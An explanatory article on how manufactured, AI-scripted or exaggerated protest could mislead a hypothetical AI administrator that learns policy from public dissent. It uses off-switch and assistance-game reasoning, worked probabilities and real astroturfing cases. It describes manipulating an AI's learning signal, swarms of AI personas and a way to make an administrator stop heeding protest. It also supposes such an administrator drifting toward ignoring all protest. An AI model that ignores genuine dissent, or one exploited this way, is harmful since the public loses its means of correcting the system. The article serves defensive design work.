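# Manufactured and Exaggerated Protest Under an AI Administrator That Learns From Dissent

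## Why an administrator that learns from protest invites fake protest

An inference-driven administrator is an AI system with governing powers that is uncertain what the public wants and updates its estimate from what people say and do, including protest. A march against a new road toll, or ten thousand objections to a zoning plan, would raise the system's estimate of the probability that the policy is a mistake. The idea comes from AI safety research, in which uncertainty about the goal keeps a powerful system open to correction. But when protest can change policy, anyone who wants a change has a reason to produce protest, whether or not it is sincere.

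Manufactured protest is visible dissent whose size, independence or authorship somebody has falsified by using fake people, borrowed names, paid participants or hidden direction. In strategic exaggeration, which is milder, real people with a real grievance overstate its strength to move policy further.

The inference-driven administrator exists only in theory, and no government runs one. Nearly all OECD governments have adopted AI in some form, according to *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026). The newer systems pursue goals over many steps, but a person still sets the goal and the boundaries. The United Arab Emirates has the boldest plan. It aims to transform half of government operations within two years, according to *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026). Its first four federal agents cover procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical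 support, according to *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026). Officials have already set the aims of that work. Albania has an AI "minister", Diella, built to fight corruption in public procurement. A year after its launch, the agency that built it was under investigation over alleged bid-rigging, according to *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (ABC Color, 2026). Diella handles tenders and does not infer the public's wishes from protests.

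### From one human to a crowd

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) is an early formal statement of the underlying idea. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human, and only the human knows U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth zero), or announce the action and wait, so the human can stop it. A rational human stops the action exactly when U is below zero, so waiting prevents the harmful actions without losing the beneficial ones. Compared with the better of the other two options, the gain from waiting is the smaller of two quantities: the expected benefit from the cases where U is positive, and the expected harm avoided in the cases where U is negative.

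Suppose a policy is worth +1 with probability 80% and −2 with probability 20%. Acting at once is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 on average. Waiting is worth 0.8 on average, because the human blocks the harmful cases. The robot therefore gains 0.4 by leaving its off switch alone, so it has a reason to do so even without any built-in respect for authority.

The result holds only if the robot is uncertain about U and the human's choice tracks U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the human presses the switch at random, waiting never beats the better of acting and shutting down. A protest is something like a press of that switch, but more distant and noisier. A staged protest is a press by somebody whose reasons have little to do with whether the policy hurts the public.

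Researchers call the general setting an assistance game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives its three principles: the robot's only objective is to realize human preferences, the robot starts out uncertain what they are, and human behavior is the ultimate source of information about them. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) presented the first provably efficient learning algorithms for the repeated version of the game. With these algorithms, an assistant that sees only the human's actions can approach about 63% of the best joint result available in hindsight. The paper also proved that guaranteeing a better fraction is computationally intractable. Both results apply to the easier case of one human who has the same goal as the machine.

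*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that, like a public administrator, serves many people with different preferences. The robot tries to maximize the sum of their payoffs, but each person cares about their own share, so the game is no longer cooperative and people can gain by misrepresenting what they want. In the learning method the paper examines, the robot fits its behavior to the average of what people demonstrate. Suppose one resident behaves as if the right level of some service were 2, and another wants 8. If the second resident behaves honestly, the average is 5, but if they behave as if the right level were 14, the average is 8, which is what they wanted. Fickinger and colleagues proved that a manipulator can compute the best distortion quickly even in much richer settings, so the difficulty of the calculation offers little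 protection.

One real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that was meant to learn conversation from its users. In less than 24 hours, pranksters had it mixing racist remarks into its conversation by sending it extreme inputs in extreme numbers. An administrator that learns from protest is vulnerable to both tactics, because people can exaggerate their complaints and submit more complaints than there are complainants.

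Human leaders have always had some version of this problem. *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) describes a political leader who takes a cue from the size of a protest movement. Some extremists protest regardless of their private information, purely to influence the leader's decision. The leader discounts turnout to account for them, and shifts policy only if the estimated number of moderate activists, whose participation is informative, passes a threshold. The leader can therefore still learn from protest despite the manipulation. But the discount works only if the leader has a fair idea how many protesters would have come regardless, and an organizer who can fake participants controls that number.

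### A worked example

Take the policy from before, which does serious harm with probability 20%. A large protest occurs with probability 60% if the policy does harm and 10% if it does not, since some harmful policies meet with silence and some harmless ones make people angry. When a crowd appears, Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) gives the new probability of harm:

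(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 60%

If a harmless policy is worth +1 and a harmful one −2, it makes sense to keep the policy only while the probability of harm is below one third, so the administrator withdraws it at 60%.

Now let an organizer, who wants policies withdrawn for private reasons, stage a protest in half of the cases where none would have occurred. The staged crowd looks just like a real one. The probability of seeing a protest rises from 60% to 80% for harmful policies and from 10% to 55% for harmless ones. The same crowd then means much less:

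(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.55) = 0.16 / 0.60 ≈ 27%

The example favors the organizer by assuming that the decision to stage a crowd doesn't depend on whether the policy is harmful. If the organizer staged crowds only against harmless policies, a protest would raise the probability of harm to about 21%, barely above its starting value.

The outcome depends on whether the administrator knows about the organizer. Suppose it doesn't, and its 60% and 10% figures come from records of protests in years when nobody had much to gain by staging one. It then treats every protest as strong evidence that a policy is harmful. Out of 100 policies, it withdraws 60, 44 of them harmless.

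Suppose instead that the administrator knows the organizer's habits exactly. It calculates a 27% probability that the policy does harm, which is below one third, so it leaves the policy alone and the organizer gains nothing. But in 12 of every 100 cases, a genuine crowd has gathered against a harmful policy, and the administrator no longer gives way to that crowd as it would have before the organizer arrived. **Manufactured protest takes away genuine protesters' influence even when the administrator is never deceived.** With these figures, staging protests in two of every seven quiet cases is enough to bring the probability down to one third, which is less staging than the example assumes.

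This gives fake protest a second, nastier use. A company that profits from a harmful policy could stage protests on many issues, clumsily enough to be caught, until the administrator stops taking protests seriously. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about online influence campaigns run by groups of AI agents. Some operators, they write, may welcome exposure because it spreads as much confusion as success would. They add that people can use false accusations of being a bot against real users.

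### Five things that can be false about a protest

Protest can be fake in many ways, and a remedy for one often does nothing about another. A crowd that protests to the administrator implicitly claims that its members exist, that they are different people, that they speak independently, that they mean what they say, and that they feel it as strongly as they say. Any of these claims can be false while others are true.

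The crudest way to fake a protest is to invent the protesters. In September 2026, a video circulated that appeared to show a huge march for Palestine in the UK. Full Fact's *Video of huge pro-Palestine rally in the UK is AI-generated* (2026) established that both the sound and pictures carried SynthID, a hidden watermark that marks the output of Google's AI tools. The marchers did not exist, and fake accounts on a petition site invent supporters in the same way, using text.

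One person can pose as many protesters. One way is to use sybils, or fake identities, each controlled by someone the count already includes. Another is to use real people's names without permission, as in a campaign against clean-air rules in California, where people disowned comments filed under their names.

Independence is harder to establish. Schroeder and colleagues point out that the "wisdom of crowds" depends on people judging separately, and that a single operator could run thousands of AI personas whose opinions only appear independent. Real people can lose their independence too. *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Neighbors for Strong Communities, a group that uses AI to rally public support, helped the surveillance-camera company Flock as residents of Knoxville, Tennessee, soured on its cameras. Critics accuse the group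 of astroturfing, which means presenting a centrally organized or funded campaign as spontaneous public opinion. If one tool writes letters for a thousand supporters, the administrator may be receiving the same argument a thousand times.

Some dependence between protesters is harmless, though, or even useful. *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (2024) models a policymaker who watches turnout, updates her belief and then decides. If she needs a moderate amount of convincing, giving potential protesters more similar information can let turnout reveal something it could not if each knew only their own separate piece. People who read the same newspaper and march together may therefore tell the administrator more than people who never discuss what they know.

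Hired protesters need not believe in the cause. Standpoint's *Rentacrowd Lives!* (2011) described picket lines in downtown Washington whose members, often homeless, long unemployed or recently retired, earned $8 an hour and had no particular interest in the cause. They reused placards by tacking the name of the new target over the old one. AI can also misrepresent a person's view without anyone being paid to protest. Antell (2026), in *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?*, recounts typing a statement against the merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. into a tool run by Neighbors for Strong Communities, which replaced it with a letter in favor. The group's spokesman conceded that this "should not have happened" and maintained that thousands of real Californians had taken part in the campaign. Both could be true, so the number of letters would not show how many people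 held the views expressed in them.

The last claim is about how strongly the protesters feel. It is false when real, distinct, and sincere people exaggerate, like the resident who wanted 8 but acted as if they wanted 14.

| | Exist? | Different people? | Independent? | Mean it? | Feel it that strongly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | no | no | no | no | no |
| Stolen names | yes | no, one author | no | nobody asked them | nobody asked them |
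| Hired crowd | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| AI-scripted supporters | yes | yes | no | often | unclear |
| Exaggerating group | yes | yes | often | yes | no |

Even a good identity check stops only fake accounts and many uses of stolen names. It does not stop hired protesters, who can show valid passports, or groups that exaggerate, whose members' papers are genuine. The only remedy for exaggeration is to change what a group can achieve by it.

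### Robustness and responsiveness

How well an administrator handles fake protest depends on its robustness, which is how little manufactured or exaggerated signals can change its decision, and its responsiveness, which is how readily genuine grievances change it. An administrator can easily achieve either one without the other.

An administrator that obeys every protest does well when no organizer is at work. Over 100 policies, it keeps 72 harmless ones and 8 harmful ones, for a total value of 72 − 16 = 56. With the organizer at work, it keeps 36 harmless ones and 4 harmful ones, and the total drops to 28. Obeying every protest is as responsive as a rule can be, but it has no robustness to manufactured protest, so whoever can gather a large crowd controls policy.

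Ignoring every protest gives 80 − 40 = 40 whatever the organizer does. It also leaves all 20 harmful policies in place and defeats the purpose of building an uncertain administrator, since a system that no behavior can influence might as well have disabled its off switch. Under heavy manipulation, though, ignoring protests scores higher than obeying them, 40 to 28, so an administrator that is only trying to do its best could gradually come to ignore them.

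*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) studies decisions based on data that the people affected can distort, such as when websites are tuned to climb search rankings or citizens game the eligibility rule for a government program. The more strongly the decision depends on the data, the harder people work to distort it and the less it reveals. This is a version of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure." An administrator that responds more strongly to protest therefore makes each protest weaker evidence. The best response, which Frankel and Kartik derive for a simple case, is weaker than the data alone would justify.

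Better knowledge of the crowd can ease that conflict. Suppose the administrator could recognize and set aside half of the organizer's staged protests without ever mistaking a genuine one. The probability of harm after a remaining protest would be 0.14 / 0.40, or 35%, which is just over one third, so the genuine crowd wins again. But the margin is thin, and any false dismissal, in which the administrator ignores a genuine grievance because it treats it as manufactured, would silence the people the detection was supposed to help.

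## Find out who could manufacture protest, and at what cost

The organizer in the worked example staged crowds for free, but real organizers have to pay for them, which is worthwhile only if changing the decision is worth more to them than the protest costs. The designer of an inference-driven administrator can therefore list, before any protest arrives, who would gain from a change in each policy, how they could produce protest, and what each method would cost.

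Let G be what an organizer gains if the decision goes its way, p the amount by which the protest raises the chance of that, C the cost of the protest, and L the expected penalty (the fine times the chance of having to pay it). The protest is worth staging if

p × G > C + L

A company with $100 million at stake would spend up to $1 million on a campaign that improved its chances by one percentage point. The administrator can look up what such campaigns typically cost (C) and roughly estimate what the company stands to gain (G). How strongly the administrator responds to protest determines how much a campaign improves the company's chances (p).

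The list should include anyone who might gain from protest. A company whose product is threatened by a policy profits from every month of delay, even if it eventually loses. Contractors earn their fee whatever happens to the policy. Officials may also want a show of public anger to support a position they already hold. All of these interests were present in a 2025 fight over air-pollution rules in Southern California.

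### The South Coast campaign

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules meant to move households from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. Zero-emission models would have had to make up 30% of manufacturers' sales in 2027 and 90% by 2036. Manufacturers would also have paid $100 per gas furnace and $50 per gas water heater sold within the targets, and $500 and $250 for sales beyond them, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*. The district expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. Two board members who opposed them put the cost at $7 billion in the Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (2025).

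With so much at stake, many groups had a reason to object. The public opponents included the Southern California Gas Company (SoCalGas), chambers of commerce and associations of real estate agents. Environmental groups and a sheet metal workers' union supported the rules.

The board usually receives only a handful of comments on an agenda item. This time it received more than 20,000 opposing messages through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform." The Los Angeles Times established this from public records, in an investigation that Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company.

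Klink and CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, described their methods in a sponsored Campaigns and Elections article, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. CiviClick contacted more than half a million people from its "database of advocates," so it obtained about one message for every 25 people. The district amended the rules halfway through the campaign, and its staff objected that people were commenting on the old version. The campaign started again and produced three times as many letters as before. Klink said CiviClick had guaranteed its results and met its targets early in both rounds.

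On June 6, 2025, the board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

Klink defends the campaign by saying it mobilized real residents. The sponsored article described the aim as "real emails from real voters." Klink told the Times that district staff had done a poor job of informing residents about the cost, and that CiviClick made it easy for residents to reach board members. Almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules. If this account is right, the senders were real, separate people who objected to the rules, but they were not independent of one another.

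It is still unclear who paid for the emails. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about the funder or the cost. Klink is also a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of SoCalGas. This connection is a good reason to ask whether the gas industry paid, but it isn't evidence that it did.

There is some evidence against the defense. When district staff wrote to people named on the comments, three of the five who replied knew nothing about them. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that one email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that the officer's own agency had drafted. Several messages that appeared to be from different people came from a single CiviClick address, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, since an advocacy platform may send mail on its users' behalf.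 In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails sent through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not written them. This evidence makes it likely that some of the South Coast comments were false, but it is not enough to estimate how many.

AI's role is also in dispute. Early reports described the comments as AI-generated. Clevinger confirmed to Takemura that CiviClick offers AI tools for personalizing messages but denied using them in this campaign.

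In February 2026, environmental and health advocates asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate, according to Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026). In March, 22 state and local officials made a similar request to the attorney general and four district attorneys, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Their request also covered a San Francisco Bay Area campaign that had used another platform, Speak4. At least ten of that campaign's emails went out in the names of people who had not agreed to them, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*. The Sierra Club was not neutral, since it had supported the South Coast rules. By mid-March nobody had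 opened a formal investigation, Takemura reported.

### Did the emails change the vote?

Klink said that CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference," and Clevinger said that they had won by one vote. Both were advertising their services at the time. Clevinger's count is also slightly off, because one changed vote would have produced a 6–6 tie and reversing the result would have taken two. Agency insiders, whose account is better evidence, told the Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision. The district's spokeswoman would not comment on that.

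The board also faced other pressure. Since late 2024, SoCalGas employees and a consultant for BizFed, a business coalition, had been sending local officials ready-made letters and a draft resolution, according to LAist's *As SoCal air regulators try to phase out polluting appliances*. Several local governments submitted almost identical letters. Some passed resolutions calling the rules a ban on gas appliances, although the district had already dropped that requirement. The day before the vote, the US attorney in Los Angeles threatened to sue if the rules passed. Some board members cited the threat as a reason for voting no, according to LAist's *Southern California air quality regulators reject plan*.

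More than 200 people signed up to speak at the meeting. Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025) quotes Carlos Rodriguez, one of the members who voted no, as saying that some constituents were "ready to run him out of town." Their anger could have come from the email campaign, the cost of the rules or the false reports of a ban.

The emails probably didn't change the minds of Rodriguez and another opponent, Janet Nguyen. In their joint statement after the vote, they wrote that they had known immediately that their constituents opposed the rules, and had "worked hard to get the message out and galvanize concern," so they were helping to produce the protest. The emails would therefore have reversed the result only if they swayed at least two of the other five opponents. Patricia Lock Dawson, the mayor of Riverside, is a plausible candidate. She told the meeting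 that it was the board's job to reduce this pollution but that Californians were struggling, and added, "I wish this were more carrot than stick." Her concern about cost could have come from the emails, from the speakers or from her own city.

So it is reasonable to think that the campaign added to the pressure, but not that it decided the vote. The evidence that it helped delay the vote is somewhat better. LAist reported that the lobbying and the thousands of comments together caused a delay of more than four months.

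An administrator that judged the emails by the board's usual handful would have taken 20,000 as overwhelming opposition. Even if every message was genuine and came from a different person, though, the senders made up only about one in 850 of the district's residents. The count also gives no hint that the campaign had approached half a million people to get it. **A designer should want to know how many people an organizer asked, as well as how many agreed.**

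### Forty-nine cents a comment

The cost of the South Coast emails is unknown, but the cost of a larger campaign has been published. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. An investigation by New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*). Broadband for America, an industry group, had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million of the fakes, or about 49 cents each.

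At that price, the contractors mostly did not recruit real supporters. In one part of the campaign, Broadband for America hired a political consultancy, which hired a second company, which hired a small advertising firm, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*. The firm claimed its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to lend their names. In fact, it had copied about 1.4 million names from a stolen database posted online, and most of the rest from its own work on an earlier proceeding. Other contractors collected personal details by offering prizes such as gift cards, according to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments* (2021).

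The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, though the organizers had ignored warning signs. This should worry a designer more than a plot would, because a contractor that has promised a certain number of supporters has a reason to invent the missing ones even if its client would prefer real people. CiviClick's guarantee created a similar incentive, though this doesn't show that the company acted on it.

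L turned out to be close to zero for the companies that wanted the repeal, because the contractors paid the penalties, years after the commission had repealed the rules. Three contractors responsible for about 5.4 million comments agreed in 2021 to pay more than $4.4 million, and three others agreed to pay $615,000 two years later, according to Insurance Journal (2023). The total of about $5 million is more than the whole campaign cost.

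There were fake comments in favor of net neutrality too. A 19-year-old college student in California submitted more than 7.7 million of them, using software and invented names, and another 1.6 million came from a source that the investigators could not identify. A sensible list of interested parties would have had the broadband industry near the top, but it would not have included the student. Some people will fake protest out of conviction or for fun, and the designer cannot identify them by estimating G. The designer therefore also needs to ask how much it would cost a stranger to add a million names.

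Like the South Coast emails, these comments don't prove that fake opinion changes decisions. Slightly more of the fake comments supported net neutrality than opposed it, and the commission repealed the rules anyway. According to the campaign's internal documents, its purpose was to give the commission's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. An official who has already decided can use fake support as cover without believing it. An inference-driven administrator doesn't need cover, but it might believe the comments.

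### Supporters by selection, and supporters by the hour

An organizer who wants real people to speak can find supporters and help only them. In July 2026, during the Flock campaign in Knoxville, Neighbors for Strong Communities texted Ashley Smith, a mother of four, inviting her to speak out in favor of the cameras and offering an AI tool to help her write to officials. Smith told Sledge that the tool would give her text only if she said she supported the cameras.

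A filter like this can make a minority look like a consensus without using false names. Suppose 10,000 residents receive the text, 2,000 of them like the cameras, and one in 20 on each side is willing to write. The tool sends 100 letters in favor, while the 400 willing opponents have to write their own, and many won't bother. The 100 letters may be sincere, but they don't show how many people disagree.

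In Knox County the filter didn't work. Smith sent officials an angry email of her own, and in August the county commission voted to cancel the Flock contract. Such a campaign therefore risks stirring up opponents. The group said on its website that it had designed and managed the campaign independently, with Flock contributing its experience of public safety technology. It has not disclosed who funds it, according to Antell, so the price per letter is unknown.

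AI drafting can also make a complaint sound more serious than the sender meant it to, as it could by inventing a hardship. Antell (2026) recounted in *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’* that the same group's website for the Paramount merger suggested that visitors describe a time when they or someone close to them had lost a job. The group's spokesman later told Antell that it had strengthened its safeguards to stop the system "inventing or inferring personal details" about participants.

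Hired crowds cost far more per head. The Washington picketers mentioned earlier earned $8 an hour in 2011. The Lens, a New Orleans news site, reported in 2018 that actors had been paid $60 each to attend city council meetings in support of a power plant proposed by the utility Entergy. Some got $200 to deliver a prepared speech. As in the net neutrality case, the money had passed through a chain of contractors. Here, though, the company that stood to benefit was penalized. The city council fined Entergy $5 million, but the plant kept its approval.

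Everyone in a physical crowd is also a possible witness, which is a risk that a list of copied names doesn't carry. Some of the actors in New Orleans talked to the reporter.

### What AI makes cheaper

The student's 7.7 million comments show that producing comments in bulk was already almost free in 2017. But as Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Puppets or partners?*, older astroturfing had to choose between scale and stealth, because a large campaign needed templates and the repeated wording gave it away. A language model can now turn one instruction into thousands of different messages for almost nothing.

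The most automated version has no human participants. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. One of these agents could spend a year chatting about the weather and the local football team before it complained about a road toll. An administrator that checked its history would see what looked like an ordinary resident.

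Schroeder and colleagues compare this with Russia's human-run operation on Twitter in 2016. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. A swarm could test millions of variations and spread the successful ones much faster than human staff. This is partly a forecast, and the paper presents the harms as conditional. The forecast is also about persuading the public, which is hard, while fake protest aimed at an administrator only has to persuade the administrator.

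A swarm still needs accounts. Faking 20,000 residents costs little more than faking one if an account requires only an email address. If the system requires proof of identity, getting past that check soon costs more than everything else.

An organizer can get around the problem by using people who can pass any check. Kunst and colleagues call this "cyborg propaganda," in which many verified people post messages that AI has written to a central plan. The organizer issues an instruction, such as to oppose a new tax. AI writes a different message for each participant, using their background and past posts to imitate their voice. The participants approve the messages and post them under their own names, perhaps with a couple of taps on a phone. The system tracks the public's reaction, and the organizer adjusts the next instruction accordingly.

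Companies already sell parts of this. Kunst and colleagues cite reporting on LogiVote, a platform that writes unique comments for users to post and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. They treat other vendors' advertising as evidence only of what those vendors say they can do.

The messages cost almost nothing, so the main expense is recruiting people. Kunst and colleagues describe campaigns that encourage participants to report the political leanings of friends and neighbors, which gives the organizer more people to approach. Organizers may also offer games or payment. Cheaper messages let smaller groups run these campaigns, but anyone who already has a long contact list still has an advantage, such as a utility with millions of customers, a union, a church or a firm like CiviClick. A designer estimating the cost of this attack should find out who owns such lists. The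 participants may agree with every word they post, so whether they should count is a separate question.

### Exaggeration by people with a real grievance

People who already have a grievance can exaggerate it without hiring anybody. The best evidence on whether this works comes from China, where local officials deal with many petitioners and have superiors who judge them partly on keeping order. According to a popular saying there, a big disturbance brings a big solution, a small disturbance a small one, and no disturbance none.

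Xi Chen's *The Power of "Troublemaking"* (2009) found that Chinese petitioners who used disruptive tactics tended to be more successful than those who petitioned quietly. Lee and Zhang's *The Power of Instability* (2013) described local officials bargaining with protesters case by case, sometimes paying them cash to go home. Neither finding proves that exaggeration works. People with worse problems may be more willing to make trouble, in which case the officials were right to give them more.

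A field experiment by Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, avoids this difficulty. The researchers sent requests for help to 2,103 Chinese county governments through their websites. Each request described a household in hardship seeking Dibao, the state's minimum-income benefit. The researchers randomly assigned each county either the plain request or a version that added a threat of collective action, a threat to complain to higher authorities, or a claim of long-standing loyalty to the Communist Party.

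About a third of the counties answered the plain request. Either threat raised the response rate by roughly eight to ten percentage points, while the claim of loyalty made no clear difference. Counties that received the threat of collective action were also more likely to reply in public. Every request described the same hardship, so adding a threat was enough to get the extra attention.

A county may have an innocent reason to answer threats of protest first. Somebody who can organize a protest probably has neighbors with the same problem, so answering them may help more people. The experiment also measured replies, which are worth much less than benefit payments. But typing a threat takes almost no effort. If threats reliably brought faster help, people with minor complaints would learn to make them too, and people too frightened or too polite to threaten would wait longer.

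An official whose career depends on preventing protests has a reason to pay people not to protest, which rewards anyone who can credibly threaten to do so. An administrator would have the same weakness if the people choosing its goals gave it a target for reducing visible unrest.

### The prices side by side

The table compares the attacks by their cost per apparent participant and the cost of producing 20,000 participants, about the number of messages in the South Coast campaign. The net neutrality figure is the campaign's spending divided by the number of fake comments. The figures for hired crowds cover only wages, not contractors' fees, and assume a two-hour picket at the 2011 rate.

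Ignoring penalties, the company with $100 million at stake would break even on 20,000 copied names if they raised its chance of success by 0.01 percentage points. To break even on a hired crowd of that size, at $60 per person, it would need an increase of 1.2 percentage points.

| Attack | Cost per apparent participant | Cost of 20,000 | What it falsifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated comments under invented names | almost nothing | almost nothing | all five features |
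| Copied names | about $0.49 | about $9,800 | different people and independence; nobody asked the named people's views |
| Mobilized residents, on the South Coast organizer's account | undisclosed | undisclosed | independence |
| AI letters offered only to supporters | undisclosed | undisclosed | independence, and strength if the tool adds details |
| Hired crowd | $16 to $60 | $320,000 to $1.2 million | independence, sincerity and strength |
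| AI swarm | almost nothing per message, plus an account | mainly the price of the accounts | all five features |
| Cyborg propaganda | almost nothing per message, plus recruiting a person | mainly the price of recruitment | independence, and sincerity if participants post for rewards |
| Exaggeration by real petitioners | a line of text, or the time and risk of a disruption | requires 20,000 people with a grievance | strength |

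## Check that each voice belongs to a different person

The student who sent the Federal Communications Commission 7.7 million comments in 2017 paid almost nothing for each one after the first. To fix this, an administrator needs a check that leaves a person's first voice nearly free and makes every further voice from the same person expensive, rather than one that makes protest expensive for everybody. *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* proposes judging identity systems by what an attacker would have to pay for a second, third or nth identity.

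An email address is weak evidence that a voice belongs to a different person. One shop in DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* offered Gmail accounts from about $1.37, so 20,000 of them would cost around $27,000. Public agencies know they need a better check. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the South Coast air district is considering human verification for every comment. A California bill introduced in February 2026, SB 1159, would let agencies ignore AI-generated comments, but they would still have to identify them.

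Stricter checks also put real people off. In a Planning Magazine interview, planner Kelly Hickler suggests asking for little more than a ZIP code, because people who fear a data leak may not comment at all. However, anyone with a stolen list of names probably has the ZIP codes too.

### Government identity

A stronger check is to ask for a passport, a driver's license or a tax number. States already try to issue only one of each per person, so the check stops invented people and makes duplicates rare. It should also stop most copied names, since a name from a stolen database doesn't come with the passport.

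How well this works depends on how the administrator reads the document. Many passports hold a chip with cryptographically signed data, which a forger can't alter without being detected. A photograph of a license is much weaker evidence. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, point out that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of somebody holding a license, and that criminals can buy photographs of real people holding their passports.

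Around 850 million people worldwide have no official identification. In any city, the people without identification probably include some with a lot to complain about, such as homeless residents and recent refugees.

The effect on dissent is worse, because the administrator is the government, or works for it, and a protest signed with passport numbers gives the authorities a list of their opponents. The US Supreme Court has called anonymous speech "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent." Adler and colleagues note that people also need to believe they are anonymous before they will speak freely. A promise to delete the list afterwards may not reassure someone who rents their home from the city.

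### Turning up in person

Because a person can be in only one place at a time, organizers can check that each voice belongs to a different person without asking for names or identity documents. They hold events at the same hour in many places, close the doors at a fixed time, and give each person one token on the way out, so nobody can collect two. An ordinary march is a looser version of this check if somebody the administrator trusts is there to count the marchers. Video isn't enough because it can be faked, as the AI-generated march for Palestine showed.

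Requiring attendance excludes anyone who can't get there. Hickler says that online commenting opened public meetings to people with caring responsibilities, mobility problems, disabilities or shift work, and a rule that counted only those in the room would shut them out again. Requiring attendance also protects names better than faces, since a camera at the door can identify people. It wouldn't keep out hired crowds, since the paid actors in New Orleans were real, distinct and present. An organizer could also wait outside the hall and buy tokens from people as they left.

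### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person who has not already received one from the same issuer. It reveals nothing else about the holder, so the administrator can count people without learning who they are, which answers the main objection to passports. The idea draws on research into anonymous credentials that goes back to the 1980s.

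The person first enrolls with an issuer, which might be a government, a charity or a company. The issuer needs a way to spot people who come back for a second credential. It can check an existing identity document, scan a body part such as the iris, or have existing credential holders vouch for newcomers. Vouching is the weakest of these at catching duplicates, since somebody with two separate circles of friends might get a credential through each.

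The person's phone then creates two linked numbers, a private key that stays on the phone and a public key that the issuer adds to its list. To sign a protest, the phone uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The phone proves that it holds a private key matching some public key on the list, so the administrator learns that the signer is on the list but not which entry is theirs.

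That alone would let one person sign a thousand times, so the phone also computes a number called a nullifier from the credential and the identity of the service receiving the signature. The same person always produces the same nullifier for the same service, so the service can detect duplicate signatures. Nobody can recover the credential from the nullifier, and a different service would receive a different nullifier.

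If an administrator treated all its business as one service with a single nullifier per resident, it could see that the same unnamed resident had opposed the toll, the zoning plan and the new police cameras, and a few facts like that may be enough to identify someone. Computing a fresh nullifier for each policy would avoid this. The administrator would also need separate proof that the signer lives in the area, since a credential from anywhere in the world shows only that the signer is a person.

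Adler and colleagues base their case on AI's inability in 2024 to pass as a person in the physical world or to break the best cryptography. Neither limit is guaranteed to last. A designer should assume the cryptography will need replacing at some point, possibly in a hurry, and have a way to re-enroll everybody when it does.

An issuer could also create credentials for people who don't exist, and a hostile government could keep dissidents from getting them. An administrator that issued its own credentials could invent supporters and exclude critics. Adler and colleagues therefore prefer several issuers, each with its own limit of one credential per person. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, also argues for several identity systems, according to Biometric Update's *Ethereum co-founder warns of privacy risks*. He thinks that trying to enforce one identity per person creates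 risks that remain even with zero-knowledge proofs.

But with several issuers, one person can also hold several credentials. This matters much more in a count of objectors than on a discussion forum, where nobody minds if a user has three accounts. If one participant in four used a second credential, a fifth of all the voices would be duplicates.

### Who has a credential in 2026

The largest system of this kind is World, formerly Worldcoin, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded. (*Personhood credentials* was written partly by people who worked at OpenAI, though they say they endorse no particular system.) World checks uniqueness by photographing people's irises with a device called the Orb. It announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. Nearly 18 million people have now used the Orb to show they are unique, according to EMARKETER's *Biometric agent verification solution raises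 trust questions over OpenAI link*. That is roughly one person in 450 worldwide.

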